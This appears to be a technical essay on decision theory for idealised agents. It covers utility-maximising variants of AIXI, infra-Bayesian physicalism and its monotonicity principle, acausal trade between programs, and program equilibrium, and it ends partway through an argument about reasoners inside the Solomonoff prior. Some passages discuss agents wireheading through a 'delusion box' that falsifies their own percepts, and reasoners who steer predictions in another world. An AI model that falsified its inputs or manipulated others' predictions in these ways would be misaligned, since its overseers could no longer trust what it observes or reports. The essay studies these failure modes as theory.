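The LessWrong user Anja replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function on the whole history of actions and percepts. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, replied that this helps only a little. Such a function can penalize actions that look like attempts to falsify percepts, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties.

Mennen's own proposal starts from the fact that the environment program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. He therefore makes utility a function u(q, a₁…aₘ) of the program q and the actions. AIXI's usual formula adds up the weights of the programs first and then multiplies by the rewards, which leaves no place for a utility that differs between programs. Mennen moves the rewards inside the sum over programs, where u can replace them:

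$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AIXI:}\quad & a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}\\[4pt]
\text{Mennen:}\quad & a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}
\end{aligned}$$

Here eᵢ is the percept of cycle i, a₁:ₘ is the sequence of actions up to cycle m, and q(a₁:ₘ) is the sequence of percepts that q returns for those actions. In the first line, the rewards are the same for every q in the inner sum, so this is still ordinary AIXI. In the second line, u can depend on anything in q's execution history, including events that never appear in a percept. Mennen assumes u is bounded.

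Mennen mentions a similar formulation by Nick Hay from 2005 and a different one by Bill Hibbard from 2012. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its history and then computes utility from that model. Mennen's formula instead averages over all the programs that fit the history, so it has no separate step for choosing a model.

The two formulas lead to different choices in the following example. Suppose an agent has one cycle left, and two programs fit its history. The 3-bit program q₁ contains a working delusion box, while the 5-bit program q₂ does not. The agent can water a plant, which will otherwise die, or try to use the box.

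| Action | In q₁ (weight 4/32) | In q₂ (weight 1/32) | AIXI's score | Score if u is 1 when the plant lives and 0 otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | Reward 1/2, plant lives | Reward 1, plant lives | 2/32 + 1/32 = 3/32 | 4/32 + 1/32 = 5/32 |
| Use the box | Reward 1, plant dies | Reward 0, plant dies | 4/32 + 0 = 4/32 | 0 |

AIXI uses the box. This agrees with Ring and Orseau's threshold, since the probability of a box is 4/5 and r̄ is 1/2. Mennen's agent waters the plant, because a false reward doesn't change what happens to the plant in q₁.

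A utility function on histories could also have produced the right choice here by giving 0 to every history in which the agent tries to use the box. Anja pointed out that this is always possible. For any u on programs, one can define a utility on histories by averaging over the programs that fit (Mennen corrected the weights in her first version):

$$\bar u(a_{1:m},e_{1:m})=\frac{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

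Suppose a lamp stands in a sealed room and no percept depends on it. Action A lights it in q₁ and action B lights it in q₂. An agent that wants the lamp lit chooses A, since q₁ has four times the weight of q₂. A utility function on histories gives the same choice if it assigns 4/5 to A and 1/5 to B, but those numbers already include the agent's beliefs about which program is real. The designer would have to work out these beliefs for every possible history, and no program can compute the denominator exactly. Mennen's form doesn't make new behaviour possible, but it lets the designer specify what is good in each program and leave the agent to judge which program is real.

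### What such an agent can care about

Mennen's agent can want the Goldbach program to print "found" for its own sake. If an environment program q runs the Goldbach program as a subroutine, that run is part of q's history, and u can assign value to it even if q never outputs the result to the agent. The same holds for any program that q simulates.

Unlike the utility function in UDT, u evaluates one environment program at a time. The agent's score is a weighted sum over the programs, so the agent cannot value the product of the amounts of chocolate in two programs. This fits the assumption behind AIXI that one program is the real environment and the weights express uncertainty about which one.

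Observations also limit what the agent cares about. The inner sum contains only programs that return the percepts the agent has received. If the first percept is "heads", every program that would have returned "tails" drops out, and what happens in it no longer counts. A program that fails as a hypothesis about the environment can still matter as a simulation inside another hypothesis. For example, one could extend q with instructions to dovetail all programs in the background. If these instructions take 30 bits, the longer program has about a billionth of q's weight. It returns the same percepts as q, so any observation that rules it out also rules out q.

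Dropping the refuted programs changes what the agent values but not what it does, just as updating made no difference in Dai's urn example. A program in AIXI's sum receives only the actions the agent takes in that program, so the agent's response to "heads" can't affect a program that returned "tails". An agent that chose a complete policy in advance would therefore have no reason to revise it later. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that an optimal policy of this kind remains optimal at all later times, except in cases of probability zero.

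In Counterfactual Mugging, an AIXI-type agent keeps its $100 even if it chooses its policy before the toss. Some of its tails programs pay $10,000 and others pay nothing, but none receives the agent's answer to "heads" as input. A tails program might contain a prediction of that answer, but the formula holds the prediction fixed while it compares the agent's possible answers. An agent that pays must keep the tails programs and also recognise that the prediction depends on its answer.

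On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov sketched an updateless AIXI that does both. It puts a universal prior over complete world programs, never removes any of them, and ranks whole policies as UDT1.1 does. A world program doesn't mark where the agent is. It counts only if its history depends on which policy one assumes the agent follows, and its utility is the reward the agent receives there. This sketch keeps AIXI's reward, so it solves a different problem from Mennen's proposal, but one could combine the two by replacing the reward with a utility function over each world's history.

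Nesov saw a problem with rewards when one world contains several instances of the agent. The instances follow the same policy but may see different things and receive different rewards, and the sketch doesn't specify which reward is the utility of that world. Another participant asked how an uncomputable agent could find itself in a computable world. Nesov answered that the construction defines which action an agent should take, and that no actual agent has to run it. But the definition still uses suppositions about actions the agent won't take, so it inherits the problem of spurious implications. The discussion didn't produce a formal solution.

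Keeping every program also has a drawback, because the prior then includes worlds that reward arbitrary behaviour, such as one that rewards people after death for never having eaten apples. *In defense of open minded UDT* adds "lizard worlds", where lizards reward agents for following policies that update on observations. The essay argues that such worlds are a bigger problem for an updateless agent, which lacks some of the ways an updating agent has of dealing with them.

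Suppose, using made-up weights, that an agent has made a detailed observation that occurs only in worlds with a total weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. If utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent's response to the observation can change the expected utility from these worlds by at most 2⁻⁵⁰. Now suppose the lizard worlds have a total weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, do not contain the observation, and give utility 1 or 0 depending on how the agent would respond to it. An updating agent discards the lizard worlds once it has made the observation. An updateless agent still counts them, and its response can change the expected utility from them by 2⁻⁴⁰, which is at least 1,024 times as much as it can change the expected utility from the worlds that contain the observation.

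### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Mennen's formula considers only programs that return a percept in every cycle up to m. But some programs return ten percepts, for example, and then compute forever without returning an eleventh. No algorithm can filter all of them out beforehand. The weights of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than the weight of the history so far. Wyeth and Hutter call the difference the semimeasure loss:

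$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_{a}\nu(xa)$$

Here ν(x) is the weight of histories that begin with x, and the sum runs over every symbol a that could come next. If q₁ stops producing output after the current cycle and q₂ continues, a history that fits both has weight 5/32. Its continuations have a total weight of 1/32, so the loss is 4/32.

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's reward sum with a general utility function on histories of actions and percepts, which requires them to decide what the missing weight means. On the usual interpretation, it is the probability that the history ends, which some authors equate with the agent's death. The utility function must then assign values to finite histories as well as infinite ones. On the other interpretation, a silent program has only failed to make a prediction. The missing weight could then belong to any continuation of the history, so the agent has a set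 of possible probability distributions instead of one.

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for combining them. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for bounded utilities equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives:

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\in\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

Core(ν) contains the distributions that give every event at least the probability ν gives it. The agent evaluates each policy as if all the probability ν leaves unassigned went to the worst possible continuations.

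One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples is a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 has a one-half chance of giving a reward of 2 and a one-half chance of stopping the environment, which then returns nothing more. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the missing weight is treated as death, always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always takes action 2, its chance of still receiving a reward in cycle t is also 2⁻ᵗ, so the total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, and the agent therefore chooses action 1.

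The result changes if the missing weight is interpreted as ignorance. The only possible rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives 1 in every cycle. Always taking action 2 therefore guarantees a value of 1. It also earns an extra reward of 1 in each cycle that the environment does return, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The total of 4/3 is higher than the value of action 1, so the agent chooses action 2.

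If 0 is the smallest possible reward, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation and death both give zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals the standard value function for discounted rewards. With negative rewards, the interpretations differ. An agent that treats the missing weight as death expects its losses to stop there, and earlier work found that such agents can become suicidal, while an agent that treats the missing weight as ignorance expects the worst losses to continue.

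In both Mennen's setting and Wyeth and Hutter's, some utility functions have no optimal policy. For example, in a version of the procrastination paradox, first pressing the button in cycle n is worth 1 − 1/n, so pressing it one cycle later is always better. Mennen requires utility to be continuous, meaning that if action sequences converge to a limit, their utilities converge to the utility of that limit. Wyeth and Hutter also require continuity and show that an optimal policy then exists. These conditions are stricter than Kosoy's, which allows utility to jump upwards at the limit.

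Wyeth and Hutter also find that the pessimistic rule can make expected utility easier to compute. Under this rule, if the utility function is continuous and a program can approach its values from below, a program can also approach the expected utility from below. This can fail when death replaces pessimism, such as when some rewards are negative. The practical gain is small, because existing approximations to AIXI need only a weaker property.

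In a summary of the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified interpreting the missing weight as death. That weight comes from programs that stop returning percepts, which may have nothing to do with the destruction of the agent's hardware. The paper concedes that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Another option is to ignore any programs that return no percept at each step and scale up the weights of the others, as Solomonoff proposed for prediction. In the perilous environment, this would remove the peril, and the agent would value action 2 at 2.

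### Whether a utility function can read any program

Mennen claimed that with his formula there is "no danger of the agent wireheading", or falsifying its own inputs to get more utility. Anja objected that this holds only if the designer can specify which combinations of programs and actions contain a delusion box, which she considered the original problem in a different form. A function that counts a picture of a living plant as a living plant would give q₁ full value while the plant dies.

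Mennen replied that AIXI can handle this because it considers programs q₁ and q₂ that send the agent the same percepts but do different things in the background. The agent's beliefs can therefore include the possibility of deception, but Anja's objection concerned the utility function, which still has to assign the right values to q₁ and q₂. So finding people or chocolate in an arbitrary execution history is as serious a problem here as in UDT.

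Observations can't correct a mistake of this kind. Suppose one program computes everything that happens in a neighbouring house, while another returns the same percepts but leaves the house empty. The second program may be shorter, because it needs no bits for chance events that the agent never observes. If it is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight of the first, and this ratio stays the same while their percepts agree. The empty house is harmless if u counts nobody in it whatever the agent does, because the second program then adds the same amount to every action's score, and only the first affects which action is chosen. But if u wrongly counts some other part of the second program as people, that error has 1,024 times the weight of the real people in the first.

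Another problem arises if no program on AIXI's list is the real environment, for example because the real environment is uncomputable. The agent may still find programs that predict its percepts well, but u then evaluates the histories of these approximations instead of the real environment's history. Because the agent selected them only for how well they predict percepts, they may not preserve what u is meant to value.

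Hibbard's approach avoids part of the objection by aiming for less than a utility function on all programs. His utility function contains specifications that the agent matches to structures in the model it has learned. Because these specifications are assumptions about the environment, he expected the approach to work only for agents that humans design to act in the physical world, not in arbitrary environments. Someone must still write the specifications. Wyeth doubts that it is easy to write a utility function for AIXI that is both safe and useful, and his paper with Hutter doesn't attempt it.

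## Preferences about which computations are physically run

Mennen's utility function has to recognise plants and people in environment programs of every kind. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, try to avoid this by attaching value to computations instead of physical states. Each of their agent's hypotheses jointly describes what every program returns and the state of the physical world. They then use an operation called the bridge transform to work out which programs the world runs. The agent has preferences only about which programs the world runs and what programs return.

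These hypotheses describe the world from the outside, as physics does. AIXI's hypotheses have to predict percepts, so they need extra rules for turning particles into camera pixels. Kosoy and Appel object that this gives some absurd hypotheses short descriptions. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black, which takes few bits to describe in terms of pixels but many in terms of particles. AIXI therefore has to give serious weight to the possibility that the laws of physics change at that moment. Kosoy and Appel's agent doesn't need such rules, because it locates itself in a hypothesis by checking whether the world runs its source code, and on which inputs.

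### Sets of distributions

Like Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic agent, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7, and a wrong bet has a loss of 1. The highest expected loss is 0.6 for betting on heads and 0.7 for betting on tails, so the agent bets on heads. If the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent has complete uncertainty about the coin.

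In *14*, a podcast interview, Filan (2022) asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging the set into a single distribution. Kosoy answered that the agent would then be doing ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which has guarantees only if the prior covers the true environment. Suppose the even bits of a sequence follow a learnable pattern and the odd bits do not. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, when only a third of them are 1s, may also fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. An agent that is part of the world can't have a full description of it, so its prior will generally have gaps of this kind.

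### The bridge transform

The theory uses four objects:

- y is a computational universe, which assigns an output to every program. Γ is the set of all such assignments, including false ones.
- x is a state or complete history of the physical world. Φ is the set of these, and each hypothesis can have its own Φ.
- Θ is a hypothesis, a set of distributions over pairs (y, x).
- α is a set of computational universes. It contains those that the physical facts leave open.

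The world runs a program, according to α, if every member of α gives that program the same output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with the product 7 × 9. If α leaves open whether the answer is 16 or 42, then nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered the product into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

The bridge transform Br(Θ) contains every assignment θ of probabilities to triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

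$$\operatorname{supp}\theta\subseteq\{(y,\alpha,x):y\in\alpha\}$$

$$\mathrm{pr}\,\chi\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta\quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The first condition requires the true outputs to be among those that α leaves open. The second condition covers every rule s that replaces one computational universe with another. The rule acts on y and leaves α and x fixed. χ then discards every triple whose new y lies outside α, and pr drops α from the rest. The remaining probabilities over pairs (y, x) must form a member of Θ. The hypothesis must therefore permit any change to the outputs that α leaves open, with the physical state unchanged. Discarding triples can bring the total probability below 1, so Kosoy and Appel allow the members of Θ to sum to less than 1.

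Suppose two programs, P and Q, each return one bit. Let 10 mean that P returns 1 and Q returns 0, so Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}. The world is a computer that runs P and shows the result on a screen. The agent is completely uncertain about both outputs, so Θ allows any probabilities for the pairs (00, 0), (01, 0), (10, 1) and (11, 1), where the second entry is the digit on the screen, and gives every other pair probability 0. Both programs in fact return 1. The table tests four candidates for α.

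| α | Programs the world would run | Test with the screen at 1 | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Neither | Changing P's output gives (01, 1), which Θ excludes | No |
| {01, 11} | Q only | Changing P's output gives (01, 1), which Θ excludes | No |
| {10, 11} | P only | Changing Q's output gives (10, 1), which Θ allows | Yes |
| {11} | P and Q | Every change leads outside α, so χ discards it | Yes |

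The transform therefore establishes that the world runs P, but it leaves open whether the world also runs Q.

A physical state can also carry information about programs without the world running any of them. If the screen showed only whether the two outputs match, a match would make it a physical fact that the pair of outputs is in {00, 11}, without making either output a physical fact.

A program can also be run with some probability. Suppose P is the only program and a faulty screen shows its output correctly 90% of the time. P's two possible outputs give the screen distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), whose total variation distance is 0.8. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability of P not being run is 1 minus this distance, or 0.2. The faulty screen behaves like one that copies P's output 80% of the time and otherwise shows a random bit.

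The test doesn't work if Θ comes from a single distribution. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of exactly one half to each of P's two possible outputs, and nothing physical depends on P. If α left P open, a rule s could change every output to 0, which would give 0 a probability of 1 and contradict the hypothesis. The transform therefore counts P as run. Kosoy told a commenter that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program always counts as running.

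### Returning 1 and being run

Let P be a program that checks Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ and returns 1 if it finds an exception. Whether P returns 1 is a mathematical fact, even if nobody ever builds a computer that could run it. In the notation above, "P returns 1" means that y(P) = 1, and "the world runs P and P returns 1" means that y′(P) = 1 for every y′ in α. The second statement implies the first because y is in α, but the first does not imply the second.

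A preference about outputs is a loss function of y alone, while a preference about what the world runs also depends on α. For example, if two agents both want Q to return 1, but the second also wants the world to run Q, only the second agent's loss depends on α.

| Situation | Loss for the first agent | Loss for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Q returns 1 and the world runs it | 0 | 0 |
| Q returns 1 and the world does not run it | 0 | 1 |
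| Q returns 0 and the world runs it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Q returns 0 and the world does not run it | 1/2 | 1 |

Each agent can connect a second computer that runs Q and shows its output. The first agent's worst-case loss is 1/2 with or without this computer, so it won't accept any added loss to connect one. The second agent's worst-case loss falls from 1 to 1/2, so it will accept any added loss below 1/2.

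The second agent's extra wish makes no difference in an environment that runs every program, because the world runs Q whatever the agent does. It therefore matters a great deal to such an agent whether its hypotheses describe the physical world as a dovetailer or as a machine that runs only some programs. Kosoy and Appel point out that hypotheses in which everything happens whatever the agent does have little influence on its choice of policy, because every policy leads to nearly the same loss under them.

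An agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life can want the world to run the computations that determine the cells in a history containing gliders. This resembles Kosoy's earlier multiversal utility function, but the new loss depends on which computations a physical world runs instead of on the output of a universe program. For an agent that wants diamonds, someone first has to choose a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and the agent then cares about computations that simulate this physics. For human values, Kosoy and Appel would replace the physics with a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. Someone would still have to write down this theory, which is much like the childhood model of the world in Kosoy's earlier proposal.

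Such an agent values a simulated diamond as much as a physical one. When Filan asked about a quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one, Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function can't really distinguish them. The loss function also doesn't count copies, because α records that the world runs a computation but not how often. Kosoy defends this with the example of a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. It is unclear whether that computer runs one copy of a program or two, and she finds no general way to decide.

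"The world runs P" may not be an objective fact. If a hypothesis excludes every computational universe where Q returns 0, then no α can contain one, so the transform counts Q as run. The agent's certainty about Q's output therefore seems to be enough for Q to count as run, even if no computer has run it. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the fact may still be physical, because the agent is part of the world and its knowledge of Q's output leaves a trace there, but they do not have a formal theory of this.

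The agent evaluates policies as UDT1.1 does, by assuming that its code follows each policy and comparing the worst expected losses. But it assumes this only for inputs with a genuine history, where the world has also run the agent at every earlier stage of the memories in the input. If someone runs its code with invented memories, the agent treats the resulting action as outside its control. Kosoy's reason is that an agent can't learn from memories it has no grounds to trust.

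### The monotonicity principle

In the toy world, the smallest possible α, {11}, passed the test because χ discarded every change. In general, whenever the transform allows some α, it also allows every smaller α that still contains y, and under a smaller α the world settles at least as many facts about programs. The agent can therefore be certain that the world runs a program, but while a program's output is still open, the agent can't become certain that the world doesn't run that program.

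Suppose an agent wants the world not to run Q, and has loss 1 if the world runs it and 0 otherwise. If the agent doesn't connect the second computer, α may be {10, 11}, with loss 0, or {11}, with loss 1. The worst-case loss is therefore 1, the same as if it connects the computer. The agent is indifferent, so any small benefit from connecting the computer would make it do so.

Kosoy and Appel show that the agent evaluates any loss function L as if it were the following one:

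$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha')$$

This function never decreases as α grows. The monotonicity principle therefore requires L itself to have this property. Roughly, for fixed program outputs, the loss can't rise when the world runs more programs. In an example from Kosoy, an agent cares only about its experiences of a red room and a green room. Having either experience must be at least as good as having neither, and having both must be at least as good as having only one. Two agents also can't have exactly opposed preferences about what the world runs, because L and −L can both obey the principle only if L doesn't depend on α.

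The formalism has this feature because any physical description may leave out detail. In the toy world, the description that mentions only the screen might omit a small light on the back of the computer that shows Q's output. If the agent had concluded that the world doesn't run Q, a finer description with the light would contradict that conclusion. Kosoy and Appel want finer descriptions to narrow the agent's uncertainty without contradicting its earlier conclusions, so the coarse description has to leave open that the world runs Q. Kosoy told Filan that even beneath quantum fields there might be something unknown that encodes many suffering people. Since the agent prepares for the worst case, it acts as if any suffering it can't rule out were already there.

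This implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, whatever happens in it. A selfish agent must regard death as the worst outcome and additional copies of itself as never harmful. Few people would accept these consequences, because people can imagine lives and worlds that they think would be worse than nothing.

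*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* describes an act that creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years, and also gives a child an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about places it hasn't observed, such as inside quarks, so it assumes they already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture and no ice creams. If the badness of n identical tortures grows like √n, and 10²⁴ copies already exist, one more adds only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ times the badness of a single torture. The ice cream keeps its full value, so the agent performs the act.

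The essay concludes that the problem affects infra-Bayesianism in general when each additional copy matters less than the last. Kosoy replied that the problem also requires uncertainty that lets anything be simulated anywhere. Her physicalism includes this assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient properties when descriptions become finer. She conjectures that learning depends on these properties, but is not sure.

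### Replies to the clash with human values

Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, starting with the most plausible, which is that humans may not be perfect physicalists. We would then need a theory of agents who think of their own minds as special but live in a physicalist universe. That might explain why people have preferences that break the principle, but it doesn't help someone who wants to give those preferences to a physicalist agent.

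The second possibility is that the formalism is wrong. One could keep only the largest sets α, but Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

They also suggest that an agent can never be certain that death is final. Someone who prefers death to torture would then be assigning some probability to an afterlife better than the worst case. This preserves the principle only by attributing to people a belief they may sincerely deny.

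The last response is to accept the principle. Kosoy and Appel argue that the principle might do little harm in practice if an AI system used it to pursue a person's values. The system would choose wrongly if its only options were the destruction of everything and something worse, or if it created several separate worlds and some of them were bad. They think the first case would mean that something had already gone badly wrong, and that there is usually no incentive for the second. But a system that serves several users might give each a separate world, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. The essay on monotonicity also reports Kosoy's argument that creating suffering uses up an opportunity to create happiness, and strongly rejects this kind of reasoning. The argument depends on better options being available, and the torture in the ice cream example would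 still count for almost nothing.

### A transform without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, returns to keeping only the largest sets. Its "conservative" bridge transform treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis requires the world to run it. In the toy world with one computer, only {10, 11} remains when the screen shows 1, so the agent concludes that the world doesn't run Q. Under this transform, an agent that wants Q not to run has loss 0 if it leaves the second computer unconnected and loss 1 if it connects it.

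Hypotheses in the new version must still satisfy a consistency condition. If a hypothesis allows y together with α, it must also allow every other member of α together with α. An agent therefore can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 while believing that nothing in the world has computed it. Similarly, if the world runs Q only when P returns 1, it must also run P.

A drawback of this change is that the agent can reach a conclusion that the transform had previously ruled out, just by excluding possibilities. Suppose a hypothesis includes one program with two possible outputs and one physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the world does run it. The original transform avoids this because it allows from the start that the program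 may be run.

Both transforms handle ignorance questionably. The original one lets unknown suffering cancel the agent's reasons to prevent more of it, whereas the conservative one makes a completely uncertain agent confident that the world runs nothing. A prior over several hypotheses can soften the second problem. Suppose the agent assigns 1% probability to a hidden light that shows Q's output. Its expected loss under the conservative transform is then 0.01 if it leaves the second computer unconnected and 1 if it connects that computer, so it accounts for the hidden light and still has a strong reason not to run Q.

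Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle reflects a real limit on learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. The 2025 post calls the missing connection to learning theory the largest gap in the framework. Nobody has proved a bound on how much more a physicalist agent loses than an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start, so it is unknown whether the conservative transform makes learning harder, as Kosoy and Appel feared.

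## Caring about other programs and agents for the sake of something else

A physicalist agent may want the world not to run a certain program, for no further reason. Agents can also care about a program because of what depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that wants money wants the predictor to return 1 because the million dollars depends on that output, but the agent has no other interest in how the predictor runs.

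### Terminal and instrumental concern

The utility function in UDT takes a vector of execution histories, which allows an exact definition. An agent has terminal concern for program j if a change in j's history alone can change its utility. In symbols, there are two histories of j, and some choice of all the other histories, for which

$$U(\ldots,E_j,\ldots)\neq U(\ldots,E_j',\ldots)$$

This test uses only the utility function, and the vectors need not be possible. For example, the Goldbach program can't print "found" when it runs by itself and fail to print it inside the dovetailer D, but the utility function still assigns a number to that combination. The goal in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* makes an agent care terminally about every program that could print the paperclip string, because each contributes to P(A) separately.

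Instrumental concern also involves the agent's beliefs. Here U never changes with j's history alone, but supposing one history of j instead of another changes the expected utility:

$$E(U\mid E_j=e)\neq E(U\mid E_j=e')$$

This inequality is necessary but not sufficient for instrumental concern. Suppose a program copies whatever the Goldbach program prints. An agent that wants the Goldbach program to print "found" would be pleased to learn that the copy prints it, but would gain nothing from a change in the copy alone. The copy is evidence of something the agent values, not a means to it. As with ambient control, no general test distinguishes evidence from means.

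The definitions give these results for a predictor, a simulator of the agent and an unrelated program:

| Program | Does its run alone change U? | Does something valued depend on it? | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor in Newcomb's problem, if the agent values only money | No | Yes, the payout | Instrumental |
| A simulator that runs the agent to decide whether to pay it in another program | No | Yes, the payment | Instrumental |
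| A simulator that runs the agent among simulated people whom the agent values | Yes | Not necessarily | Terminal |
| A simulator that runs the agent and discards the result, if the agent values nothing in it | No | No | None |
| The Goldbach program, if the agent wants it to print "found" | Yes | No | Terminal |
| The Goldbach program, if the agent values only money | No | No | None |

An agent's influence over a program doesn't imply that it cares about the program, or vice versa. The agent's output determines what happens in the simulator that discards its result, but the agent doesn't care about that simulator. It does care terminally about the Goldbach program, which it can't influence.

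### Trade between separate programs

Suppose program P₁ contains an agent that values paperclips, and P₂ contains an agent that values staples. Each agent can make either 2 of the item it values or 3 of the item the other values. Nothing can pass between the programs, and neither agent can observe the other.

| | Staple agent makes staples | Staple agent makes clips |
|---|---|---|
| Clip agent makes clips | 2 clips, 2 staples | 5 clips, 0 staples |
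| Clip agent makes staples | 0 clips, 5 staples | 3 clips, 3 staples |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each agent gets 2 more of its own good by making that good, whatever the other does. The clips that the staple agent makes stay in P₂, so it has something to offer the clip agent only if the clip agent terminally values clips in P₂. The clip agent's concern for the staple agent is instrumental, because the staple agent matters to it only as a maker of clips.

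Call making the other agent's good "giving" and making one's own "keeping". Let p be the probability that the staple agent gives if the clip agent gives, and q the probability that it gives if the clip agent keeps. Giving is then worth 3p clips and keeping is worth 2 + 3q, so giving is better when

$$p-q>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

Being sure that the staple agent will give is therefore no reason for the clip agent to give. If p and q are both 1, the clip agent gets 5 by keeping and 3 by giving. Giving is better only if the staple agent's choice depends strongly on the clip agent's. If each agent matches the other's choice with probability m, whatever that choice is, both should give when m is above 5/6.

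The agents may also give the two programs different weights. Suppose both use the Solomonoff prior and P₂ is one bit longer than P₁, so that a clip in P₂ counts half as much as a clip in P₁. The clip agent would then refuse to trade even if the dependence is perfect, because it would give up 2 clips to get 3 that count as only 1.5. Both agents gain if the clip agent instead spends half its effort on staples, making 1 clip and 1.5 staples in P₁, while the staple agent makes 3 clips in P₂. If each item counts as 1 in P₂ and 2 in P₁, the clip agent's total rises from 4 to 5 and the staple agent's from 2 to 3. However, the agents now also have to agree on the size of the gifts without communicating.

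### Agents that read each other's code

Game theory has exact models of how one agent's choice can depend on another's. In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. One such program gives if the other's text is identical to its own and keeps otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 2, because the other player's program then keeps, so the pair is an equilibrium. Two programs that always keep are also in equilibrium, so the model shows that trade is possible but not that it will happen.

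Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space in either program ends the trade. In 2010, Slepnev replaced the comparison with a search for proofs. His agent looks through all proofs up to a large fixed length for one that shows that it and the other agent return the same output. It gives if it finds one and keeps otherwise. Two such agents give to each other, for the following reason:

1. Let s be the statement that both agents return the same output.
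2. If s has a short enough proof, both agents find it and both give. In that case s is true.
3. The proof system can verify this from the agents' code, so it proves "if s has such a proof, then s".
4. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then provides a proof of s, as long as the agents' limits are large enough.
5. Both agents find this proof and give.

The two agents may be written in different languages and have different length limits. *Controlling Constant Programs* stresses that the algorithm succeeds in a nontrivial game in which an agent has to prove how another agent's choice relates to its own.

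In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues used provability logic to study similar agents without length limits. Their FairBot gives if Peano arithmetic proves that the other agent gives to it. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never gives to an agent that keeps. But it gives to an agent that gives unconditionally, even though keeping would have earned it 5. PrudentBot keeps in that case because it also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the other agent keeps against a program that always keeps.

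| Program | Facing an exact copy | Facing a rewritten copy | Facing one that always gives | Facing one that always keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's text comparison | Gives | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| FairBot | Gives | Gives | Gives | Keeps |
| PrudentBot | Gives | Gives | Keeps | Keeps |

Each of these programs receives the other's code. The clip agent receives nothing from P₂, so it would have to work out which agents P₂ contains and how they reason, and the staple agent would have to do the same for P₁. If they can't, the models give them no reason to expect the required dependence.

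In a comment below *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Omega asks two people to design one AI each, and the AIs then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. The commenter thinks it reasonable for people to defect in such a game, and that each designer should then make the AI defect too, even if this requires an exception to its decision theory. The commenter dislikes such exceptions and proposes that an AI should instead return whatever its creator would have wanted for each input, but is unsure how this rule relates to UDT. A designer who switches to a defecting program changes what the other program does in Tennenholtz's game, but not when the code is hidden, unless the designers' own choices depend on each other.

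### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Trade requires agents on both sides to act. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants of one program might influence another world without its agreement, by influencing what people there predict with the Solomonoff prior. The argument has these steps:

1. Some short programs run universes in which reasoners evolve and gradually gain control of their surroundings.
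2. The prior gives weight to programs that run such a universe and output what happens at a particular place in it. Whoever controls that place controls the output.
3. Some of the reasoners care about other worlds. They work out that someone there makes important decisions with predictions from the prior.
4. They calculate the data this person has seen and reproduce them at the chosen place, so the data don't eliminate their program.
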